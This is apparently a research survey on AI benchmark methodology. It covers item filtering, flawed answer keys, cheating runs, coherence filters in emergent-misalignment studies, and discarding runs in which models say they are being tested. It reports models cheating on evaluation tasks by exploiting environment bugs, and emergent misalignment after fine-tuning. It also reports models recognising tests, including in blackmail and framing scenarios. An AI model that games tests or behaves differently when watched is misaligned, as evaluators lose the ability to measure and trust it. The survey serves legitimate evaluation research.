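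The filter may not have caused all of this, because MMLU-Pro also reviewed the questions after filtering them, and the published data don't separate the two steps. For safety benchmarks, the results suggest checking which model families dominated the panel before comparing later models from those families with others, and not reading much into the ranking of models near the lowest possible score.

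### Items filtered against one model

When only one model is used to filter a test, its particular weaknesses have more influence on which items remain. Li cites an earlier study in which Phang and colleagues filtered language-understanding tests against one model at a time. Every filtered test became harder for all the models, and the models' ranking depended on which one was used for filtering.

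Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used a single model to filter a benchmark of 11,990 multiple-choice questions published by the Ukrainian commission that examines candidates for judge. Some answers can be recognised without the question because only one option reads like real law. To remove those items, he showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the four options without the question eight times, shuffling their order, and dropped any item it got right at least five times.

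Haiku answered 1,419 items correctly all eight times. Guessing would produce almost no such items, so the filter was detecting something repeatable and not just lucky answers. Ovcharov then tested other models on the 8,128 items the filter kept, without showing the questions, and many were still easy for the strongest models.

| Model | Kept items, with the question | Kept items, options only | Removed items, options only |
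|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, used for filtering | 57.5% | 20.4% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 95.8% | 51.5% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0% | 32.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 55.2% | 24.4% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.6% | 29.2% | 33.7% |

The options-only scores on kept items come from nearly the whole set, while the other columns come from smaller samples. Chance is 25%, but a model can beat chance by favouring one position. Llama 3.1 8B answered "A" to 92% of the items, and A was correct for 29% of them, which explains almost all of its score. Ovcharov calculated the score each model would be expected to get from its position preference alone. GPT-5.6 scored 26.5 points above that baseline and Sonnet 8.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which he tested later, scored 24.0 and 10.5 points above theirs.

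The strong models might have memorised the questions, which had been public since July 2024. To check this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it. Gemini reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, so it had probably seen some of the questions. But with the question removed, neither Gemini nor GPT-5.4 answered those items better than the rest, so memorisation doesn't seem to explain their scores.

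Haiku's 20.4% is below chance because the filter kept the items on which its preferred option was wrong. Other models also tended to lose more points from the filtering the more they agreed with Haiku. The correlation across 12 models was 0.89, but it falls to 0.58 without Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers barely depended on the content of the options. Among the models whose answers did depend on that content, GPT-5.6 agreed with Haiku least and lost the fewest points.

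Running Haiku more times would not have solved this. Repeated runs show more precisely which items Haiku can answer without the question, but GPT-5.6 recognises correct options that Haiku doesn't. The same could happen if evaluators used one model to remove safety prompts that are too easy to recognise as harmful. The remaining prompts would be difficult for that model, but a stronger one might recognise them from cues the first missed.

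Rewriting the wrong options didn't produce a neutral test either. The options-only score fell to 16.8%, and a score that far below chance means the options still contain clues to the answer, since a model could learn to avoid the ones that look right. Ovcharov found no such clues in LEXam, another set of law exam questions. Its options are short references, such as "i and iii", to statements in the question, so a model that sees only the options has nothing to recognise.

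## Removing flawed items after the scores are known

Besides giving away the answer, an item may have a wrong answer key, a prompt that leaves out something the grader checks for, or a grader that rejects good answers. Such items distort the scores of every model that takes the test, so evaluators have a good reason to remove them. Whether removing them makes the scores more accurate depends on where the evaluators look for flaws.

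### How many items are flawed

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) checked 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks with a tool called Auto Benchmark Audit. One AI agent collects a benchmark's files. A second agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, reads each task's prompt, reference answer and grading code, and imagines giving only the prompt to five experienced people in the field. A flaw is major if hardly any of them could tell from the prompt what would pass, and minor if they could work it out with some effort. A task that is clear but very hard does not count as flawed.

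The tool reported major flaws in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. Mathematics had the lowest rate of major flaws, at 13.2%, and safety and alignment had the highest, at 42.2%. About half of the issues in safety benchmarks concerned grading, for example, unreliable judge models. The rate of major flaws varied widely between safety benchmarks, with 115 of 116 tasks flagged in PrefCleanBench but only 6 of 200 in SAGE-Eval.

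The researchers compared the tool's findings with fixes that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, had proposed independently. Those fixes dealt with 21 separate issues. The tool found 14 of them exactly and another 3 in part. Counting only exact matches, its recall was 67% and its precision 58%. Including partial matches, they were 81% and 71%. The precision figures are probably too low, because some of the tool's other findings were real flaws that the maintainers had missed. When people reviewed 56 major findings from 12 benchmarks, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. None of those 12 was a safety benchmark, so the 42.2% has less support than the overall figure.

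Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and a model solves a problem if its code change passes tests it can't see. The increases are in percentage points, since the leading system went from 79.2% to 90.8%, and they seem to include the effect of removing tasks with only minor flaws. Removing only the tasks with major flaws raised the top scores on SWE-bench Verified by about 5 points.

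On SWE-bench Verified, the top three systems stayed the same, but one system rose eight places and another fell eight. Those two had started only two points apart, so removing the same number of tasks at random would probably have moved some systems too.

### Reviewing only the failures

Reviewers who check only the items that a model failed can bias its score, even if they never make a mistake. They can find right answers that a grader rejected, but they never see wrong answers that a grader accepted, because those count as passes.

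Suppose a benchmark has 500 items. The grader rejects every answer on 50 items, accepts every answer on another 20, and works properly on the other 430. A model whose true accuracy is 60% passes 258 of the 430 properly graded items and all 20 of the items where the grader accepts everything, for a total of 278.

| Items removed | Items left | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 278 | 55.6% |
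| The 50 that reject right answers | 450 | 278 | 61.8% |
| The 20 that accept wrong answers | 480 | 258 | 53.8% |
| Both kinds | 430 | 258 | 60.0% |

Reviewers who check only failures find the 50 flawed items there and miss the 20 among the passes. Every item they remove is flawed, but the resulting score is 1.8 points too high. That is still closer to the correct score than the raw score, which was 4.4 points too low. If there were instead 20 flawed failures and 30 flawed passes, the two errors would cancel out and the raw score would be exactly the correct 60%. Removing only the 20 flawed failures would then raise it to 62.5%.

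Repairing the items instead of removing them makes little difference. If the reviewers in the first example fix the 50 faulty graders, the model passes 30 of those items and scores 308 out of 500, or 61.6%.

The size of the remaining error depends on how many lenient graders are left. In the first example, 20 of the 450 remaining items (4.4%) have lenient graders, which lowers the measured failure rate by the same proportion. A true failure rate of 40% appears as 38.2%, and one of 2% appears as 1.9%. This hardly matters when lenient graders are rare, but if a judge model overlooks half of all harmful answers, rereading only the answers it marked as harmful will leave the failure rate at about half its true value. The randomly refusing model with an apparent d′ of 0.64 benefited from the same kind of review.

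### Audits that used model results

Auto Benchmark Audit has two modes. In static mode, the auditor sees only the task's files. In trajectory mode, it also sees the test results and recordings of an agent attempting the task. The survey of 168 benchmarks used static mode, so models' failures can't have influenced its figures. The rescored leaderboards used trajectory mode.

On the eight benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited both ways, the share of tasks found to have major flaws was 8.5 percentage points higher in trajectory mode than in static mode. On average, static mode gave a major rating to only 53% of what trajectory mode rated as major. Recordings can reveal real problems that the files don't, such as a web page that no longer loads, and reviewers fully agreed with 23 of 25 major findings from trajectory mode on SWE-bench Verified. The leaderboard scores imply that the researchers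 removed roughly 100 of the 500 tasks, and that the leading system had passed fewer than half of those but 91% of the rest. Broken graders would produce that pattern, but so would an auditor that looks harder for flaws when it can see that the agent failed.

The researchers considered this objection and found that the agent had passed a fair number of the tasks that trajectory mode flagged, sometimes more than among those that static mode flagged. Trajectory mode therefore doesn't just flag the tasks the agent failed. But it could still be more likely to flag a flaw when the agent failed the task, and comparing the two modes can't rule this out.

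In both modes, the instructions also direct the auditor mainly to check whether competent people would write solutions that the tests reject, though they mention tests that accept wrong answers. Among the 21 issues that the Terminal-Bench 2 maintainers fixed, only one clearly let agents pass without doing the work, because files left in the task's environment made cheating possible. One case proves little, but the tool missed this issue, and it is the kind of flaw that such instructions would make an auditor overlook.

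OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that deliberately selected problems based on a model's failures. OpenAI had built the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and keeping 500 that seemed sound. For the audit, it took the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

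Two kinds of tests, which OpenAI calls "narrow" and "wide", reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests were narrow: they required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests were wide and checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

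The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, are flawed. The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to the problems o3 had trouble with, not to the other 362. Since o3 solved those consistently, few of them can have tests that reject right answers, but some may have tests that accept wrong ones. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found insufficient tests in 5.2% of the benchmark, or 26 problems. If none of those were among the 82, and if their tests accepted every answer, removing only the 82 would make a model truly right 80% of the time look about 1.2 points better than it is. The real error is probably smaller, because weak tests still catch some wrong answers.

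Flawed problems can also give a model credit it doesn't deserve. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the engineers had judged almost impossible, and OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen the solutions during training. In one case, its written reasoning included the software version that introduced a parameter the tests required but the description didn't specify. Suppose two models each pass 400 of the 500 problems, but the first passes none of the 82 flawed ones and the second passes 31. Without the 82, the first model scores 95.7% and the second scores 88.3%.

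OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified instead of removing its flawed problems, and recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Auto Benchmark Audit's static mode found major flaws in 85 of the 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks it checked (12%), compared with 21 of 500 in SWE-bench Verified (4%). Static mode clearly misses many flaws, though, since OpenAI's engineers found 82 flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified.

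The research organisation Epoch AI also used model results in an earlier review of SWE-bench Verified, singling out 85 problems by examining the outputs of the top five submissions. When it runs the benchmark itself, it excludes problems for a different reason. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, it leaves out 16 that don't run reliably on its computers, for example because their tests need internet access. Without them, GPT-5 Mini's score on the public leaderboard would change from 59.9% to 59.8%. The exclusion could raise a score by at most 3.2 points, if a model solved every other problem and none of the 16, and various leaderboard runs had between them solved 11 of the 16. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 problems and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, so their published scores are for slightly different sets of problems.

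### The same practice in medical testing

A failure on a benchmark is a disagreement between the model and the answer key. Medical laboratories have also tried to settle disagreements between tests by rechecking only those cases, a method called discrepant analysis. To evaluate a new test for an infection, they run it alongside an established one and, if the results differ, use a third test to decide which was right. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* reports that this usually makes the new test look better than it is, by an amount that depends on how accurate the tests are.

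Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are infected. The new test and the established one each miss 20% of the infections, independently, and neither gives false alarms. Both detect 64 of the infections, each detects 16 that the other misses, and both miss 4. If the laboratory treats the established test as correct, it counts 80 infections, of which the new test detected 64. The new test's measured hit rate is therefore 80%, which is correct in this case.

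Now the laboratory applies a perfect third test to the 32 disagreements. It confirms that all 32 patients are infected, which raises the total number of known infections to 96. The new test found 80 of these, so its hit rate becomes 83.3%. This estimate is too high, even though the third test is perfect, because nobody rechecked the 4 infected patients whom both earlier tests had missed. These patients correspond to benchmark items where the model and the answer key agree on a wrong answer.

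The third test also corrects the new test's false-alarm rate. Before the recheck, the 16 infections that only the new test had found were counted as false alarms, which made the rate 1.7% instead of the true 0%. Discrepant analysis can therefore improve one measure while making another worse.

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* singles out the practice in its discussion of inappropriate methods. Laboratories still investigate disagreements, but some no longer change the results afterwards. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports 86 disagreements between a new test and an established one. A third test agreed with the new one in 55 of them, but the researchers did not reclassify any result. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection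 Panel* follows the same policy.

*Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* develops another solution, which Meier suggested in 1998. The laboratory applies the third test to all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, then uses the sample to estimate how many errors the remaining agreements contain. In the 500-item example, 20 of the model's 278 passes were due to lenient graders, so a random sample of 100 passes would include about seven of those 20, enough to show that the problem exists and roughly how large it is. The method works less well when shared errors are rare. In the infection example, both tests were negative for 904 patients, only 4 of whom were infected, so a sample of 100 would usually contain none of the 4.

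### Finding wrong answer keys from many models' answers

Some audits use nothing but model results. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answer keys by comparing the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Item response theory, which comes from research on human exams, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each item together. In the version they used, the probability that a model's answer matches the key is

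P = L + (U − L) · σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The value of a sets how steeply the probability changes with ability. L is the probability for a very weak model and U is the probability for a very strong one.

On a sound item, stronger models match the answer key more often. If the key is wrong, they should match it less often, because they are more likely to know the right answer. Land and Bikel therefore fitted the formula to each item twice, once with U set to 1 and once with U set to 0. With U at 0, the formula reduces to L · (1 − σ), which falls as ability rises. They flagged the 874 items, about 5%, for which this second version fitted better.

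To check the flags, they used GPT-5.4 to judge each item from several strong models' assessments. It classified 81% of the flagged items as having a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious items, it marked the key as wrong in 95% of those with a single best answer. These figures may be too favourable, because both the flags and the checks relied on strong models. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models made almost no difference, but that does not rule out mistakes that strong models share.

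The method also needs many models. Precision among the 100 most suspicious items was 98% with all 114 models but 71% with seven. Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, review a study of a simpler rule that did even worse. Researchers flagged a question whenever two models gave the same answer and that answer differed from the key. This caught only 35.3% of the flawed questions, although it wrongly flagged about 7% of the sound ones.

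Using many models removes the dependence on one model's luck, but the search still covers only one kind of error. It misses a wrong key if strong models agree with it. Before fitting the formula, Land and Bikel also set aside 1,685 items on which all the generative models gave the same answer, and a large share of these were safety items. They separately examined the few that every model got wrong, but this check could not detect a wrong key that every model matched.

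On a safety test, stronger models may also do worse on an item because they are more dangerous there, for example because they are better at carrying out a harmful request. The results would look the same as those for an item with a wrong key, so an evaluator who automatically removed the item would delete the most important finding. Land and Bikel give a similar warning about hard questions on which strong models all choose the same tempting wrong answer. They say that a flag puts an item in a "review queue" and does not show that its key is wrong.

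Flawed items can be worth keeping because they can help detect models with an unfair advantage on a benchmark. On benchmarks that test which answer people prefer, one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the flagged keys, while other reward models agreed with 38%. The first model may have trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Deleting the flawed items would have hidden this gap, as well as GPT-5.2's 31 suspicious passes.

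### Who maintains safety benchmarks

Developers could avoid much of this by correcting their benchmarks regularly and retesting every model on the new version. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had built AI safety benchmarks. Only one updated his regularly. The other four had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to do so. One had intended to update his, but lost the incentive because he never learned whether anybody was using it. Another said the new data he would need was hard to get. Five people recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts can't represent the whole field, but Li and colleagues also note that the field has no established rules for when to revise or retire a benchmark.

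If the developers don't correct flawed items, other people have to decide which items are flawed, often after seeing how their own models scored. Flaws are harder to judge in safety items than in code. One of the developers, who works on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm, and needed group discussions and several rounds of labelling to reach consistent answers. A reviewer who reads only a model's failures on items like these can find good reasons to excuse many of them, but might find equally good reasons to reject some of the passes if they read those too.

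## Discarding runs as cheating, incoherent or refused

Even when an item is sound, some runs are hard to score. The model may pass by cheating, write gibberish, refuse to answer, or say that it thinks it is being tested. Evaluators often discard these runs, which shrinks the denominator and changes what the score measures.

Suppose a model makes 100 runs on a set of tasks. It passes 40 without cheating, fails 30 without cheating, and passes the other 30 by cheating.

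| Treatment of the cheating runs | Success rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40/100 = 40% | How often the model does the task as intended |
| Discard | 40/70 = 57% | How often it succeeds in runs where it doesn't cheat |
| Count as successes | 70/100 = 70% | How often it gets a passing grade |

None of these rates measures how often the model would succeed if it had no way to cheat. If it would have completed a share q of the 30 cheating runs honestly, its success rate without cheating would be (40 + 30q)/100, which can be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Discarding the runs gives the correct rate only if q is 57%, meaning that the model is as likely to cheat on tasks it can do as on tasks it can't. If it mostly cheats when stuck, and q is 20%, the correct rate is 46% and discarding overstates it by 11 points.

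How evaluators treat cheating runs can also change which model scores higher. A second model that never cheats and succeeds in 50 of 100 runs scores higher than the first if evaluators count cheating as failure, but lower if they discard the cheating runs or count them as successes.

The US standards agency NIST warns that loopholes can make comparisons unfair by penalising models that stick more closely to the intent of the instructions. It adds that a score gained through a loophole may not predict a model's performance outside the test. NIST defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, so a run can count as cheating even if the model broke no written rule. This definition suits measuring ability, but evaluators may have to decide which solutions were unintended after seeing them.

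### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, the treatment of cheating changed one model's result by a factor of more than 20. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, was trying to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it from about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, which each model typically attempts eight times. It scores each run as a pass or a fail and fits the curve

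P(success) = σ(β[log h − log t]).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The S-shaped curve σ is the same as before, and it equals one half when t = h.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

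| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The 270-hour estimate is far outside the range that its tasks can measure. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why that interval is so wide. METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

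A simplified example shows how much a few long tasks can affect a time horizon. Suppose a model passes 80% of its runs on one-hour tasks. It makes eight attempts at 16-hour tasks, with two honest successes, two honest failures and four cheating runs. Its success rate on the long tasks is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 75% if cheating counts as success. Fitting METR's curve to the two success rates gives time horizons of 4.7 hours, 16 hours and more than 600,000 hours, respectively. The last figure is absurd because success falls only from 80% to 75%, so the curve doesn't reach 50% until far beyond the longest task. If the model had cheated in all eight long runs, discarding them would have left only the one-hour tasks, which many different curves would fit equally well.

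METR's real data also include few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. Even excluding tasks without regard to the results can greatly change the measured time horizon of a model near this limit. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and an evaluator might reasonably leave them out in case a model has trained on them. When METR tried this with Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon fell from 12.0 to 7.2 hours, mainly because the model had done well on a handful of public AI research tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks.

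How cheating runs are handled also determines which model looks most capable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, whose preview version had reached at least 16 hours. If the cheating runs had been discarded or counted as successes, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been far ahead of both.

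METR's standard rule is a sensible way to measure what a model can do without cheating. But it isn't the cautious choice for ruling out a dangerous ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Even 11.3 hours could be too high, since any cheating that METR failed to detect would have raised it. METR also believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so a different setup might have produced fewer ambiguous runs. The cheating is itself a safety result whichever rule an evaluator uses for the capability score, and METR reports it as one of the model's undesirable tendencies.

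### The coherence filter

Studies of emergent misalignment discard runs for a different reason. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues described the effect in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o on insecure code and it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

Most later studies use the same scoring method. A judge model gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that the coherence requirement excludes gibberish and refusals, which might also get low alignment scores. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing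 Persona Subspace*, adds that without this requirement, the misalignment rate would rise whenever a model became less fluent.

Researchers apply the coherence filter in two ways. Some divide the number of coherent, misaligned answers by the number of all answers, which counts incoherent answers as not misaligned. Others divide it by the number of coherent answers, which leaves incoherent answers out. The difference is often small. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unpopular opinions about art and music, then collected 1,200 answers to general questions. Of these, 918 were coherent, and 54 of the coherent answers were misaligned. They report the rate as 5.9%, which is the share of coherent answers. The share of all answers is 4.5%.

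### When most answers become incoherent

In one of Nadaf's experiments, the two calculations give opposite results. He added a pattern associated with reckless characters to the internal activations of a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, without training the model further. Larger doses made the model more misaligned, until one dose made most of its answers incoherent.

| | Highest dose with fluent answers | One dose higher |
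|---|---|---|
| Coherent answers | 98.1% | 4.7% |
| Coherent and misaligned, as a share of all answers | 45.4% | 5.4% |
| Misaligned, as a share of coherent answers | about 46% | 87.4% |

(The 5.4% is slightly higher than the share of coherent answers, probably because Nadaf averages that rate by question and leaves out answers on certain topics.)

Nadaf argues that the effect never reversed and that the rate in the second row fell only because so few coherent answers were left. On its own, that row would suggest that the larger dose had made the model much safer. The third row supports his argument, but not strongly. He collected 700 answers at each dose, so 4.7% is only about 33 answers, and they may not be typical of the rest. If the larger dose garbled well-behaved answers more often than harmful ones, the share of misaligned answers among the coherent ones would rise even if the model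 had become no more misaligned.

As in the cheating example, the data can only put bounds on the overall misalignment rate. If 87.4% of the coherent answers were misaligned, and 4.7% of all answers were coherent, then coherent misaligned answers make up about 4% of the total. The overall rate could be anywhere from 4% to 99%, depending on how many of the incoherent answers would have been misaligned had they been coherent. At the lower dose, only 1.9% of the answers were incoherent, so the same calculation gives a range about two percentage points wide.

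The filter may exclude no answers from models that have been through ordinary training. In the same study, every answer from the trained models in the main experiments was coherent, and the lowest coherence score among 2,100 answers from one set of these models was 70. Other training reduces coherence more. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets each to build the EMERGE benchmark. The share of coherent answers fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 23.0 points in Ministral-3-14B, but by less than one point in Gemma-4-31B. They warn that where coherence drops this much, the misalignment rate may describe a skewed subset of answers.

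### Stricter filters and answers on the training topic

To keep only clearly coherent answers, *Conditional misalignment* raises its coherence threshold from 50 to 99 in one variant, which puts a code template in the prompt. A harmful answer with a coherence score of 95 therefore counts in the ordinary test but is discarded in the variant, so comparing the two mixes the effect of the prompt with the effect of the filter.

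Filtering is unlikely to explain the main result, however. GPT-4o trained on a mixture containing 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under the ordinary prompt and 25.0% of the time when the prompt asked it to fill in a code template. Even if none of the answers discarded from the template test were misaligned, the filters would have had to remove more than 98% of that test's answers for the rate over all of them to be as low as 0.4%.

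The study also discards answers because of their subject. If a model trained on insecure code answers a general question with a substantial piece of code, the researchers drop the answer before they look at its alignment score. They also drop recipes from a model trained partly on poisonous recipes. The models were trained to write code or recipes, so these answers are not evidence that bad behaviour has spread. But a model that answered every question with a poisonous recipe would have no answers left to score, and the lack of misaligned answers would not show that it was safe.

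Nadaf also excludes answers on the topic of the training data, which make up about a third of the answers that his two scores would otherwise class as misaligned. In one experiment, he compared ordinary training with training under a restriction meant to prevent misalignment. The misalignment rates were 33.7% and 33.3% with the on-topic answers included, and 22.6% and 20.9% without them. Excluding them widened the gap from 0.4 to 1.7 points, although the model's answers were the same.

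Domingues and colleagues mostly avoid this by removing questions instead of answers. They assign every question a subject and drop those that match the subject of a model's training data before they test the trained model. The exclusion therefore can't depend on that model's answers, and the original model's score covers the same questions. However, this method can remove many questions. They kept 98.4% of the questions for insecure code, but 49.8% for a dataset of made-up facts on many subjects.

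### Refusals

Whether a refusal belongs in the denominator depends on the behaviour being measured. EMERGE measures eight behaviours, and Domingues and colleagues keep refusals in the denominator for four of them, because refusing is the right response: dangerous content, abusive content, anti-human views, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. For the other four (hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination), they compare the answer with a reference, so they drop refusals, which contain no answer to compare.

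Excluding refusals from scoring can make a change in willingness to answer look like a change in accuracy. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 factual questions and gets 12 of the other 60 wrong, for an error rate of 20%. After training, it gives the same answers to those 60 but also answers the other 40 and gets 24 of them wrong, so its error rate rises to 36%. Users see more wrong answers, but the model is no less accurate on any question it already answered.

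Domingues and colleagues checked for this by recalculating every change using only the questions they could score both before and after training. The results correlated with the originals at 1.00 across 752 combinations of model, dataset and behaviour. Refusal rates also changed little, with average shifts between −6.3 and +3.8 points. The check rules out differences between the questions scored before and after training as the main cause of the results. It can't show how a model would have done on questions it never answered coherently, because those are missing from both calculations.

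Other studies drop refusals even when refusing may be the right response. *Conditional misalignment* excludes any answer that its judge labels a clear refusal instead of scoring for alignment. Under that rule, a model that refuses 50 of 100 questions and gives five misaligned answers has a misalignment rate of 10%, rather than the 5% it would have if refusals counted. If a safety measure works by making the model refuse more often, the score leaves out part of its benefit.

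### How much the thresholds matter

The cut-offs of 30 and 50 are conventions, and moving them slightly can change a rate a great deal. Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers from a model trained on a legal dataset. The misalignment rate was 26.9% if an alignment score of exactly 30 counted as acceptable, and 42.0% if it counted as misaligned. Judge models tend to give round numbers, so many answers score exactly at a cut-off. Nadaf's judge gave a score of 20 or 30 to more than four fifths of the answers in one set of 2,100.

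Gupta and colleagues partly fixed this by averaging all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities. The rate was then 32.7% whether or not a score of 30 counted. Averaging doesn't solve the problem of choosing a judge. On the answers from the model trained on unpopular opinions, the rate based on raw scores rose from 3.7% to 8.0% when GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge.

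Rankings are more stable than rates. Domingues and colleagues recalculated their ranking of eight models at 15 combinations of coherence cut-offs from 30 to 70 and alignment cut-offs from 10 to 50. The correlation with the original ranking never fell below 0.976, the value produced by a single swap between neighbouring models. All the swaps were among four models with similar scores, and the two most and two least affected models never moved. The study used probability-weighted scores from two judges, so this stability may not extend to studies that use one judge's raw scores. It also did not test a coherence cut-off as strict as 99.

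The direction of a change also tends to stay the same when the cut-off changes. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested whether training models to answer consistently reduced emergent misalignment, and recalculated the results with alignment cut-offs from 20 to 40. At every cut-off, the sign of the change was consistent in more than 96% of 75 training runs. But the training had less effect on answers that scored below 20, so the usual cut-off of 30 makes the training look more useful against the most harmful answers than it is.

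### Eight selected questions and 48 pre-registered ones

The misalignment rate also depends on which questions researchers ask. Betley and colleagues reported on eight questions they had chosen after seeing results and another 48 they had pre-registered. GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the eight and 6% on the 48, according to both Nadaf and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). With every question weighted equally, the rate over all 56 is 8%.

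Schreiber and Goldstein think the difference suggests selection effects. They note that the original paper describes the eight as chosen for "showcasing interesting behavior". They trained GPT-4o again, once on insecure code and once on secure code as a control, and compared average alignment scores.

| | Trained on insecure code | Trained on secure code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight selected questions | 84.1 | 95.7 | 11.7 |
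| 48 pre-registered questions | 83.4 | 89.9 | 6.5 |

The gap between the insecure and control models is almost twice as large on the eight selected questions because the control model did better on them. The insecure model's average was about the same on both sets. However, averages can hide a difference in how often a model gives very bad answers, and the rates of 20% and 6% in the original study count only those answers.

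On the eight questions, 7.5% of the new insecure model's answers scored below 30, compared with 20% in the original. Some of that drop may be regression to the mean, since Betley and colleagues picked the questions using answers from their own models. Differences in training or judging could also explain it. Selection can't easily explain the difference from the control model, which gave misaligned answers only 0.2% of the time, because nobody used either of the new models to choose the questions.

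The dispute is therefore more about the size of the effect than its existence. Schreiber and Goldstein accept that the original work demonstrated the core phenomenon, and built a set of 240 prompts to measure it more broadly. *Conditional misalignment*, which shares four of its five authors with the original study, still uses the eight questions, some in modified form. It mostly compares the same model's answers with and without a cue from its training, and choosing the questions beforehand can't by itself create a difference between those two conditions. The paper also argues that an average can hide failures on particular questions. When the prompt contained such a cue, one version of GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 8.0% of the time on average, but 30.4% of the time on a question about gender roles.

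The eight questions vary just as widely in Schreiber and Goldstein's replication. The insecure and secure models differed by 32.1 points when asked for their one wish and by 29.9 when asked what they would do as ruler of the world. They differed by less than four points on three of the other questions, so a score based on all eight depends heavily on the wish and ruler questions.

Questions chosen to bring out misalignment in one model may also fail to reveal it in others. In Nadaf's tests of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, three of the eight questions never drew a misaligned answer from any trained version. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while controls trained on the same code presented as teaching material did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, which reverses the original finding. After training on insecure code, the eight open models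 tested by Domingues and colleagues had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the selected questions, even though their discrimination scores had clearly worsened.

The eight questions work better for comparing how strongly different kinds of training affect models overall. Across the 104 models that Domingues and colleagues trained, the rate on the eight questions correlated at 0.84 with the average change in the eight behaviours. Using all 56 questions raised the correlation to 0.90.

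## Discarding runs in which the model says it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so evaluators sometimes set aside the runs in which it says it is being tested. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic took its main case studies from transcripts in which the model did not mention an evaluation, but warned that this was far from conclusive. According to a passage of the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld the full results of three extreme scenarios that gave the model the chance to commit blackmail, attempt a murder and frame someone for financial crimes. It did so because the model often said it was being tested in these scenarios, and Anthropic expected that it had also recognised the test in runs where it did not say so.

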